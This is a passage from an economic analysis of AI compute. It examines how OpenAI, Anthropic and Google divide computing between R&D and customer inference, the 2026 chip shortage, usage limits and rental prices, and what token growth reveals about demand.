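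Companies also use models to write synthetic data for training other models. They evaluate each new version by running it on thousands of test questions, which is inference because it doesn't change the model's parameters. A company could therefore truthfully say that its chips spend most of their time on inference, even if most of its computing goes to R&D.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences of growing inference depend crucially on whether it serves outside users or is part of training inside the company. Classifying computing by its purpose is therefore more useful than classifying it by the kind of calculation. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies keep a log of chip-hours that labels every job, for example as R&D, external inference, internal inference or monitoring. One of their sample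 disclosures uses an illustrative figure of 66% for the share of computing that goes to capabilities research.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing as one of three things the public should be able to track. For the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, the company estimated that AI-driven research took about 12% of its R&D compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Both are shares of R&D compute, so they don't show how large R&D was compared with customer inference, for which the best evidence is financial.

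### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI has estimated how OpenAI divided its spending on computing in 2024. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, but it is unusually detailed. It is based on press reports about documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September of that year. The reported figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the cost of research spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI was spreading this cost over two years and had therefore spent $2 billion on research. On that assumption, training and research (R&D) made up $5 billion of a $6.8 billion total, or 74%, and inference made up the other 26%. Spreading the cost over three years instead would raise R&D's share only to 77%.

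A bigger uncertainty is the cost of running OpenAI's models in Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, which Microsoft presumably paid itself. Epoch AI thinks this was probably less than the cost of OpenAI's own inference. If the two costs were equal, inference would have been 42% of the companies' combined spending on OpenAI's models. The documents also relied on forecasts for the last quarter of the year.

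Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025. The largest run was probably GPT-4.5's, which Epoch assumed used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For example, 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 an hour would cost about $350 million. All the final runs together came to around $500 million, a tenth of R&D spending. Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models accounted for the rest.

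Two Chinese developers show a similar pattern. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Three companies are too few to test whether developers that are catching up need fewer experiments because they can copy what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. Chips often sit idle between experiments or after a job fails, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

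The size of a model's final training run is a poor guide to how much research a company is doing. OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's. But Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more computing overall, since OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If $9 billion of that was for R&D, about $7 billion was for inference, a split of 56% to 44%. This estimate is rough because the R&D figure is a projection and the total was reported separately, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also describes OpenAI's 2025 split as roughly even.

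OpenAI's reported accounts for the year are hard to use for working out how it divides computing between training and inference. In an ordinary income statement, the line closest to customer inference is cost of revenue, the amount a company spends to deliver the product it sells. Training and experiments belong under research and development (R&D). But R&D also includes researchers' pay, and cost of revenue can include payment fees and customer support. A company may also record computing for its free users as a marketing expense.

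According to Cape Fear Advisors, Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs, or about $17 billion. If that $17 billion were all in cost of revenue, OpenAI's total cost of revenue would be about $21 billion, far more than the $13 billion it earned. So a large part of the money probably paid for R&D, or for serving people who use ChatGPT free. The payment figures don't show how much, and some of the money may have been Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue rather than a charge for computing.

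### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's S-1 shows that compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the 2026 amount went to R&D and that less than a third, by estimate, went to serving customers.

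Serving customers therefore cost less than $3 billion, on revenue of $16.3 billion, while R&D cost at least $4.5 billion. R&D could have cost much more, depending on how much was spent on other uses, such as internal inference outside research.

The split between training and running models is partly an estimate, because the same chips can do both. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built to assign work to different kinds of chips at several cloud companies. If a chip serves customers during the day and runs experiments at night, the company has to decide which use to charge for the chip's idle hours.

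Cloud companies also sell Claude on their own platforms. Epoch AI estimates that the computing they use for this would add roughly a quarter to Anthropic's total. If the $8.945 billion excludes that computing, the upper limit for customer inference rises from a third to about 47%.

| Company and period | R&D | Customer inference | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) | Includes forecasts; excludes Microsoft's products |
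| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion (56%) | about $7 billion (44%) | Inference is the remainder after a projection for R&D |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | over $4.5 billion (over 50%) | under $3 billion (under 33%) | May exclude computing at cloud partners |

Anthropic's R&D compute spending has clearly grown. The company spent $2.3 billion on computing in the first half of 2025. Even if all of that went to R&D, its R&D compute spending nearly doubled in a year, to at least $4.5 billion.

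Anthropic also tracks its revenue per dollar of computing, but this ratio doesn't measure how computing is divided between training models and running them. In the second quarter of 2026, the company earned $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar spent. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), it spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, and the ratio fell to about 1.7. The ratio could have fallen because Anthropic gave more of its chips to research. But it would also fall if the company cut prices, or paid more for the same computing, as it did that quarter for short-term capacity.

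### Google's half for Cloud

Epoch AI reports that Google has said about half of its machine-learning computing goes to Google Cloud. Both that half and the rest include serving customers and research, so the figure can't be used as the split between the two.

Cloud rents chips to other companies, so when Anthropic trains a model on chips rented from Google, that training is in Cloud's half. Cloud's half also includes customer inference, from businesses using Google's Gemini models. The other half includes research and training at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, as well as the systems that recommend videos and choose advertisements. It presumably also includes the inference behind Google's consumer products, such as its search summaries. Since most of Google's tokens seem to come from outside its API, a good deal of its inference probably happens outside Cloud. The share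 of Google's computing that goes to inference could be well below or well above half.

### Should training and inference cost about the same?

In early 2024, Altman said that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Language models at the time trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens. A token takes about three times as much computing in training as in inference, because training also works backwards through the calculation to find how to adjust the parameters. One training run therefore took about as much computing as 30 trillion tokens of inference, close to OpenAI's total for a year.

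Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that this was not a coincidence, because developers can substitute one kind of computing for the other. They can train a small model on much more text than usual, so that it matches a larger model but takes less computing to run. Or they can use less computing for training and have the model reason for longer, or generate many answers and pick the best. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each technique can cut one kind of computing by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

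A simple version of the argument assumes that a model's performance depends on the product of powers of the two amounts:

performance = *T*^*a* × *I*^*b*

*T* is the computing for training the model and *I* is the computing for running it, with the number of requests fixed. The exponents *a* and *b* measure how strongly performance responds to each. A small extra amount of computing improves performance in proportion to *a* ÷ *T* if it goes to training and *b* ÷ *I* if it goes to inference. If one of these were larger, the developer could get the same performance for less by moving some computing across. At the cheapest division they must be equal, which gives:

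*T* ÷ *I* = *a* ÷ *b*

If the exponents are equal, the developer should use the same amount of computing for training and inference. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference. Using 10 units for each would give the same performance, because 10 × 10 = 1 × 100, and would reduce the total from 101 units to 20.

If the training exponent, *a*, is twice the inference exponent, *b*, training should get two thirds of the computing. With 300 units, that means 200 for training and 100 for inference. A developer that split the 300 units evenly could get the same performance from 284 units by raising training from 150 to 189 and cutting inference from 150 to 95. The best division would give one use ten times as much computing as the other only if its exponent were ten times as large, and the techniques that Epoch AI reviewed don't suggest a difference that large.

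Under the formula, growth in usage doesn't necessarily raise the share of computing that goes to inference. Suppose the exponents are equal and the number of requests rises tenfold. Keeping the same quality with the least total computing then means using about 3.2 times as much for both training and inference, which leaves their shares unchanged. Each request gets about a third as much computing as before, and better training makes up the difference.

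### Testing the argument

The later figures fit the loose form of the prediction, which is that neither amount should be ten times the other. OpenAI spent 2.8 times as much on R&D as on inference in 2024 and about 1.3 times as much in 2025. Anthropic's ratio was above 1.5 in the first half of 2026.

This test isn't hard to pass, partly because it is unclear what *T* should include. The argument is about training the model that customers use, and the final training run is the closest match to that. In 2024, OpenAI spent more than three times as much on inference as on final runs, so inference spending is higher than *T* if *T* excludes experiments and much lower if *T* includes them. An experiment can also improve several later models, so its cost doesn't belong to any one of them.

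If OpenAI had followed the formula exactly, with *T* as all of R&D, the ratio of its exponents would have fallen by more than half in a year. A fall that large is possible, because OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in late 2024, and they made extra computing at inference more productive, which would raise *b*.

A simpler explanation is that a developer pays for research before the resulting models have any customers. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D in 2024, less than the roughly $7 billion it spent on inference in 2025, when many of the resulting models were in use. Any company growing this fast will look as if it spends a lot on research relative to inference in a single year's accounts, because it is developing models for next year's larger customer base while serving this year's customers.

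The argument also assumes that developers know how much demand to expect and can buy as much computing as they want. Epoch AI acknowledges that the assumption about demand is false in practice. And a company short of chips may turn customers away to protect its research if it thinks falling behind its rivals would hurt it more than losing sales.

Epoch AI thinks its conclusion would most plausibly fail if the known ways of substituting training for inference reach their limit. A developer can shrink a model only so far before more training stops making up for its smaller size. Beyond that point, serving more requests takes more inference, so the inference share rises with the number of customers.

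### What a rising inference share could mean

Suppose a company uses 60 units of computing for R&D and 40 for customer inference. Several quite different changes would raise the inference share from 40% to 57%.

| Change | R&D | Inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Twice as many customers | 60 | 80 | 57% |
| Twice as much reasoning per request | 60 | 80 | 57% |
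| The same research at half the cost | 30 | 40 | 57% |
| Half as much research | 30 | 40 | 57% |
| R&D doubles and inference quadruples | 120 | 160 | 57% |

The company's total computing would help narrow down the cause, since it rises in some of these cases and falls in others. A count of requests would distinguish new customers from longer reasoning. Cheaper research is much harder to tell from less research because both look the same in the accounts, though they have opposite implications for a company's future models. In practice, a leading developer that halved the cost of its experiments would probably run twice as many, leaving the share unchanged.

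Better efficiency can also hide growth in use. If the company doubled its customers and halved the computing each request needed, its inference share would stay at 40%.

The last row of the table resembles what happened at OpenAI. Its inference spending rose almost fourfold between 2024 and 2025, from $1.8 billion to about $7 billion. R&D spending grew by 80%, but its share fell from 74% to 56% because inference spending grew faster. The shares alone could wrongly suggest that OpenAI was turning from research to selling its products.

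The amount of R&D compute is more relevant to AI progress than its share of total compute. For instance, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, by the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), attributes much of Anthropic's faster research to growth in the amount of R&D compute. Spending is an imperfect measure of compute because a dollar buys more of it each year. Epoch AI has therefore estimated how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference together. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

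| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because their parent companies also use AI chips for other purposes. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than half of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were operating worldwide. The rest served smaller developers, open models and older kinds of AI, such as recommendation systems.

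The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported, because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses. That capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during 2025. If R&D used 74% of capacity at the start of that year and half at the end, the amount used for R&D roughly tripled, from about 285,000 H100-equivalents to 870,000. This is approximate, because it applies each year's spending split to the chips in place at the end of that year.

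How developers divide their computing can also change how they compare. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had nearly one and a half times as much computing as Anthropic. But if OpenAI was using half of its chips for R&D and Anthropic two thirds, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for R&D, only about 10% more than Anthropic's 790,000.

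## Does reported usage measure demand or the supply of chips?

A company can report only the tokens it has enough chips to process:

observed use = the smaller of (what customers want at the current price) and (what the company can serve)

Suppose a company can serve 100 units a month and its customers want 200. If new chips raise its capacity to 150, its token count grows by 50%, although its customers want no more than before. Suppose instead that its customers want only 80 units at first and 240 a year later, while capacity rises from 100 to 150. The count then grows from 80 to 150, or about 1.9-fold, while demand triples.

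When chip supply limits usage, all the growth in tokens comes from chips ordered earlier. A forecaster who cites both the token growth and the capital spending behind those chips is partly counting the same evidence twice. The token growth does show that customers used the new chips, but its pace depends on how fast the chips arrive.

Companies are rarely short of chips at every hour. If customers want 120 units in the morning and 40 at night, a company with capacity for 100 turns away a sixth of the morning's requests and leaves more than half its chips idle at night. One company's shortage can also raise a rival's token count. The technology blogger Alderson describes programmers switching to OpenAI's Codex when Anthropic tightens its limits.

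### How much could the world's chips serve?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world could generate with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s by the end of 2025, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that all of these chips run the open model Kimi K2.6 and that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second.

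| Input and output tokens per request | World capacity, output tokens a second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million |

Epoch AI had only rough proxies for demand. One starts from the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, of whom about 47% used AI daily in a 2025 survey. If each of them generated as many tokens as Epoch AI estimates the average Meta employee does, together they would need about 200 million output tokens a second. If each spent the $300 a day that Apple allowed some engineers, they would need about 4 billion a second.

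Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, for a fixed model and request length, as companies install more chips and the chips get faster. It puts growth in demand at about tenfold, based on Google's token totals and Exponential View's estimates for all providers. At those rates, demand grows 2.9 times as fast as capacity each year, and a surplus of a given size lasts for:

years = ln(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4)

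Capacity of 20 billion is five times the demand of 4 billion, but the surplus disappears in about 18 months. This result depends heavily on which figures one compares.

| Capacity | Demand | Surplus | Time until it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion (short requests) | 4 billion | 5-fold | 18 months |
| 6 billion (medium requests) | 4 billion | 1.5-fold | 4 to 5 months |
| 6 billion (medium requests) | 200 million | 30-fold | about 3 years |
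| 500 million (long requests) | 4 billion | none | already an eightfold shortage |

The second row is a fairer comparison than the first, because Epoch AI assumed medium-length requests when it converted the $300 into tokens. However, 4 billion is probably much higher than current demand. Exponential View's 5 billion tokens a second also looks large beside these capacities, probably because it includes input tokens. If there are eight input tokens for each output token, the output is about 560 million tokens a second, or about 3% of the capacity for short requests.

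By this estimate, the world may have had plenty of chips, but the estimate assumes that every chip serves requests all the time. Leading developers use half or more of their computing for R&D, so much of this capacity is unavailable to customers. Epoch AI also doesn't know how large the models behind current demand are, and it guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6. However, the estimate leaves out the remaining 60% of the world's AI computing, which would add capacity.

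Many of the chips are also unavailable to the companies that need them most. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If they had a fifth of the Blackwell capacity and used half of that for customers, they could generate 2 billion output tokens a second for short requests, but only 50 million a second for the longest ones. So people could have trouble getting access to Claude while chips elsewhere did less urgent work.

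### Is demand growing tenfold a year?

Most of the published series have grown more slowly than that. Google's token total grew 6.7-fold a year, its API 4.6-fold, and China's official count nearly eightfold until March. OpenAI's API grew a little over sixfold a year, or ninefold if its last two figures were five months apart instead of six.

If demand grows 6.7-fold a year instead of tenfold, the fivefold surplus lasts 28 months instead of 18. At 4.6-fold growth, it lasts more than five years.

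Anthropic is an exception, since its quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year. If its average price per token fell, its token volume grew even faster. But Anthropic was also gaining market share, so its growth is a poor estimate of worldwide growth.

All of these series are imperfect measures of demand because they leave out requests that companies couldn't serve. If Google was short of chips, demand for its models grew by more than 6.7-fold. A company short of chips can still report fast growth by processing more tokens per chip. For example, if new chips increase capacity 3.4-fold and smaller models double the number of tokens per chip, the count can grow 6.8-fold while every chip stays busy. Google's growth therefore doesn't show whether demand or capacity was the limit.

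Alderson uses a different proxy, the number of commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub. GitHub's chief operating officer said that commits were growing at an annualized rate of about 14-fold over three months. But many of these commits come from AI agents, which need chips to run, so a chip shortage would limit commits too.

### Rationing in 2026

The most direct evidence of unmet demand is a company limiting what its customers can use. Anthropic first tried to move use to quieter hours by doubling the five-hour usage limits on most plans from 13 to 28 March 2026, except between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays (*Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). Later that month it made limits run out faster during those hours. An employee said about 7% of users would hit limits they wouldn't have hit before (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Weekly limits stayed the same, so a subscriber who could work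 in the evening lost little.

Some of the heaviest users said they reached their five-hour limits within 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic also stopped some outside tools from using its flat-price subscriptions. Policy researcher Lennart Heim told the magazine that companies preferred such limits to higher prices because everybody could still use the product.

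Anthropic's API was also unreliable. In April The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the API was available 98.95% of the time, which is about 92 hours of downtime a year, and that the company was losing business customers to OpenAI as a result. Software faults can also cause outages, so not all of that downtime is evidence of a chip shortage.

OpenAI had more computing but still had to choose between projects, and it shut down its video app Sora to free chips for coding and business products. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of "very tough trades" over projects the company wasn't pursuing for lack of computing (quoted in Tunguz, 2026). At Google, Pichai said in February that capacity was the top question keeping him up at night, according to a collection of executives' statements by Tunguz. Executives have a reason to say this, since investors would much rather hear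 that a company is short of chips than short of customers. Anthropic's limits are stronger evidence of a shortage because they annoyed paying customers.

New chips eased the shortage somewhat in May. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company was doubling Claude Code's five-hour limits on paid plans, ending the peak-hour reduction and raising its API limits considerably. Anthropic's $47 billion run-rate in late May was based mostly on the weeks after this change, so part of the increase since April may have come from customers who had already wanted to use more. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many requests it had been refusing, so we don't know how large that part is.

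Usage limits can spread demand over the day, but once the chips are busy day and night, limits can only turn people away. Companies can also ration by price. Anthropic began moving business customers to a $20 fee per user plus token charges in April, and explicitly linked the change to the shortage, according to the consultancy BCG. An employer that wants more tokens now has to pay for them, so customers with less valuable uses drop out.

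### What chip rents show

Many AI companies rent chips by the hour, so rising rents are another sign of scarcity. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year contract for an Nvidia H100 rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Many people had expected the chip to become much cheaper as Blackwell replaced it. Half the providers the firm asked for 64 older chips had none left, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to arrive before August or September. SemiAnalysis sells rental data and helps arrange rentals, so it sees the market closely but also benefits from interest in it.

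A steep rise in chip rental prices can reflect limited supply as well as demand. Memory prices jumped in January, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new installations. AI developers also renewed their contracts for old chips, which kept those chips off the market. SemiAnalysis still considers demand from AI agents and from image and video generation a major cause of the rise.

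Rents kept climbing into the autumn. The price-data company Ornn tracks what customers pay for an hour on a Blackwell B200 chip.

| Date in 2026 | Price per hour |
|---|---|
| About February | $2.75 |
| April | $4.08 |
| Early September | $6.38 |
| 8 November | about $9.95 |
| 23 November | $9.07 |
| Early December | $8.92 |

The two spring prices come from The Decoder. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) gives the November prices. It also reports that the price of the newer B300 had fallen 24% from its October peak and that of the older H200 16% from its November peak. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) gives the September and December figures. By early December the B200 was about 10% below its peak but still cost more than three times as much as in February. SemiAnalysis reports a lower B200 price, $6.62, and a smaller increase since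 September, 20% instead of 40%.

In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. The publication's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out spare servers. SpaceX, which rents out chips on a large scale, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers pay. Small customers had been paying extra because chips were scarce, and that premium had nearly disappeared.

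One cause of the fall in chip rents was a new US rule against giving Chinese users remote access to advanced chips. The head of one cloud company estimated that the rule might return a gigawatt of computing to the market, about half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Those Chinese users presumably wanted the chips as much as before, so this part of the fall isn't evidence that people want less AI. Ornn's head of markets called the fall a one-time dip, and Silicon Data, another index provider, had seen no effect on demand.

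Anthropic's reported decision not to renew its contract for SpaceX's cluster of about 50,000 H200 chips looks more like weakening demand, though Anthropic may simply be replacing old chips with better ones. 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month once all the contracted capacity arrives. The cluster would cost about $180 million a month, or 6% of that, at the price SpaceX was offering new customers, about $5 per chip per hour. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says Anthropic will very probably want much more of its capacity, but Anthropic's executives have told analysts that the agreement won't continue past the middle of 2027. Both have a commercial interest in what they say, since Musk is selling the capacity and Anthropic would benefit from a lower price.

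Rental prices also seem to be diverging by cluster size. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Musk's statement that deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while some large, tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. If he is right, a price index based mainly on small rentals could fall while the largest AI developers were still short of chips.

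### Could cheaper models end the shortage?

Epoch AI's forecast holds the model fixed, but customers can switch models. If a smaller model can do the job, the same chips can serve more people. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compared eleven open models with eight closed ones and found that the cheapest open model of similar ability completed a task for about a fifth of the price. Price isn't the same as computing, but if the computing per task also fell to a fifth, demand for chips would fall by 80% unless people asked for more tasks. The number of tasks would have to increase fivefold to restore the original demand.

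*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that this year's fall in token prices has increased use, but that growth in spending has slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending the fastest, and that a fairly cheap model can do a lot of work. This is good evidence that efficiency can relieve pressure on budgets. It is weaker evidence that efficiency can relieve pressure on the supply of chips, because chip rents were still rising for most of the year.

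Phillips treats the gap between falling token prices and rising rents as a sign that AI companies' costs are further and further above what they can charge. That doesn't follow from the two prices alone:

chip cost per token = rent per chip-hour ÷ tokens per chip-hour

If rent doubles while each chip processes five times as many tokens, the chip cost per token falls by 60%. A company could then halve its prices and still earn a better margin. Phillips also mentions a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, which could squeeze margins. To tell whether price cuts come from lower chip costs or from a price war, one would need to know how many tokens each chip handles.

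Efficiency can also create demand. A task that wasn't worth doing at a dollar may be worth doing at 20 cents, and a better small model can handle work that nobody would have given the previous one. Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive in a shortage. Programmers and others who gain the most from those models would pay the higher price, while everyday users would move to small models that keep improving. If so, total token counts could grow quickly even during a severe shortage of the best models.

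### Telling a surge in demand from an expansion of supply

A token count becomes much more informative alongside rents and waiting. Waiting here includes queues for chips, usage limits and refused requests.

| Tokens | Chip rents | Waiting | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rise | Gets longer | Demand is growing faster than capacity |
| Rise | Fall | Gets shorter | New capacity is serving customers who had to wait or pay more |
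| Hardly change | Rise | Gets longer | Capacity has stopped growing, but demand hasn't |
| Hardly change or fall | Fall | Gets shorter | Demand is weakening |

Chip rents are a better guide to the balance of chip supply and demand than token prices, which also fall when models become more efficient. But most rental contracts last for months or years, and providers that rent by the hour tend not to change their prices until nearly all their chips are in use or too many are idle. For hourly rentals, SemiAnalysis therefore considers the share of chips in use a better sign of demand than the price.

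The spring of 2026 fits the first row. Token counts and rents were rising while Anthropic tightened its limits, so demand was probably growing faster than token counts. For Anthropic, May looks more like the second row, but rents kept rising across the market. This suggests that Anthropic's new chips relieved its own shortage but not everyone else's.

Late November and early December are harder to classify. Rents have slipped and some servers are unsold, but Google's latest token figures and Anthropic's latest revenue figures mostly cover October or earlier. If the next figures show continued fast growth while rents keep falling, new supply is the likelier explanation for the lower rents. If token growth stalls as well, chip sellers probably expected more demand than there was.

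## Does growing usage show that AI is becoming more capable?

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, who each give it 10 tasks a month, and the average task takes 1,000 tokens. That makes a trillion tokens a month. A year later it has 150 million users, 13 tasks per user and 3,600 tokens per task, and the total is about seven trillion:

growth in tokens = growth in users × growth in tasks per user × growth in tokens per task = 1.5 × 1.3 × 3.6 = 7.0

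Google's token total grew about as fast as the one in this example in the year to May 2026. In the example, the number of tasks slightly less than doubles (1.5 × 1.3 = 1.95). Tokens per task account for two thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up.

Knowing the three factors still wouldn't show why they rose. Several quite different causes could produce the same numbers.

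| Cause | Users | Tasks per user | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable models | People join because the model can now do their work | Users find more jobs it can do | Users hand over whole programs instead of single functions |
| Lower prices | More people can afford it | Users stop saving it for important questions | Developers let the model read whole files instead of extracts |
| Better distribution | The chatbot appears in an office program that millions already have | A button next to every document invites requests | The program attaches the user's files to each request |
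| Wordier models | No effect | No effect | The model reasons for longer before giving the same answer |

Models can't attract users just by being wordier, so in this example the other two factors would have to grow for other reasons. But a model that used seven times as many tokens for every task could produce the whole sevenfold rise, and the move to Gemini 2.5 Flash may have raised tokens per request more than sevenfold.

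Companies publish little data on these factors. Google's Gemini app gained about 350 million users in a year to pass a billion, growing roughly 1.5-fold. Pichai reported in the *Q4 earnings call* that daily queries per US user in AI Mode had doubled since its launch. Google hasn't published tokens per task for either product, although that factor could well have grown the most.

### What OpenRouter's users do with their tokens

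a16z studied records of billions of OpenRouter requests, which totaled over 100 trillion tokens and came mostly from the 13 months to November 2025. The records include each request's model, time and number of tokens, but not its text. To find out what people were asking for, OpenRouter used a Google program to sort about 0.25% of requests by topic, based on at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt.

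The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025, and the average output grew from about 150 to 400. Total tokens per request therefore grew nearly fourfold, or a little over twofold a year. Tokens per task probably grew faster, because an agent can make dozens of requests to finish one task. Models that reason before answering went from a negligible share of tokens at the start of 2025 to more than half.

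Programming caused most of the growth in prompt length. Programming requests often had more than 20,000 input tokens, while prompts in other categories stayed short. Programming's share of all tokens rose from about 11% in early 2025 to over 50%, though the 11% is less reliable because consistent topic labels only began in May. Its share of requests is smaller than its share of tokens because its requests are longer. If they are 3.5 times as long as other requests, they account for half of the tokens but 22% of the requests.

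OpenRouter's customers are far from typical. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that most are app developers, and that they are disproportionately young companies and start-ups. Nagle and Yue (2025) put the platform at just under 1% of the market for running language models. Its data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, companies that buy directly from a model developer or run models on their own servers, and AI companies' internal use. Its usage is also unusual, with roleplay accounting for more than half of the tokens that open models processed. The study is good evidence that some developers moved quickly towards agents and programming, but it can't show how far everyone else did.

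a16z also tracked how many users came back to a model in later months. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month, many more than among later starters. The study's explanation is that these models were the first to solve some difficult problem, and that customers who had built a product around the solution had little reason to leave. No group of users stayed with Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick in the same way.

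If that explanation is right, retention is better evidence of new capabilities than growth is. But the study's most extreme example of loyal early users is GPT-4o mini, a small model, and those users may have stayed because it was good enough for its low price. People who try a model in its first month may also be more committed to begin with.

### How much of the growth can lower prices explain?

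Price elasticity is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. a16z compared the models on OpenRouter and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. This estimate is probably too low because it compares different models, and better models tend to cost more but still attract heavy use.

Demirer and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing companies that sell the same open model at different prices. They estimate an elasticity of 0.55 when they ignore differences between models and 1.11 when they account for them. However, a company that cuts its price takes some traffic from rivals selling the same model, which adds nothing to total use. The elasticity of the whole market should therefore be lower than 1.11, at least in the short run. OpenRouter's software also sends many requests to cheaper sellers automatically,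 so users' decisions account for only part of the measured response.

Google's costs fell a long way in 2025. Pichai reported that the company had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% over the year. If a seller passed on a saving that large in full, its price would fall to 22% of the old one, and use would change by:

growth in use = (1 ÷ 0.22)^elasticity

| Elasticity | Basis | Growth in use |
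|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Different models compared (a16z) | 1.1-fold |
| 0.55 | Ignoring differences between models (Demirer and colleagues) | 2.3-fold |
| 1.11 | The same model from different sellers (Demirer and colleagues) | 5.4-fold |
| 1.29 | Needed for sevenfold growth | 7.0-fold |

The margin of error around 1.11 includes 1.29. But since the figure for the whole market should be lower, a price cut of this size probably couldn't produce a sevenfold rise within a few months. It might over several years, which would give companies the time they need to design products around cheaper tokens.

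These elasticities don't apply to most of Google's own tokens, because users don't pay for them. Lower serving costs instead mean that Google can afford to offer more, such as summaries on many more searches.

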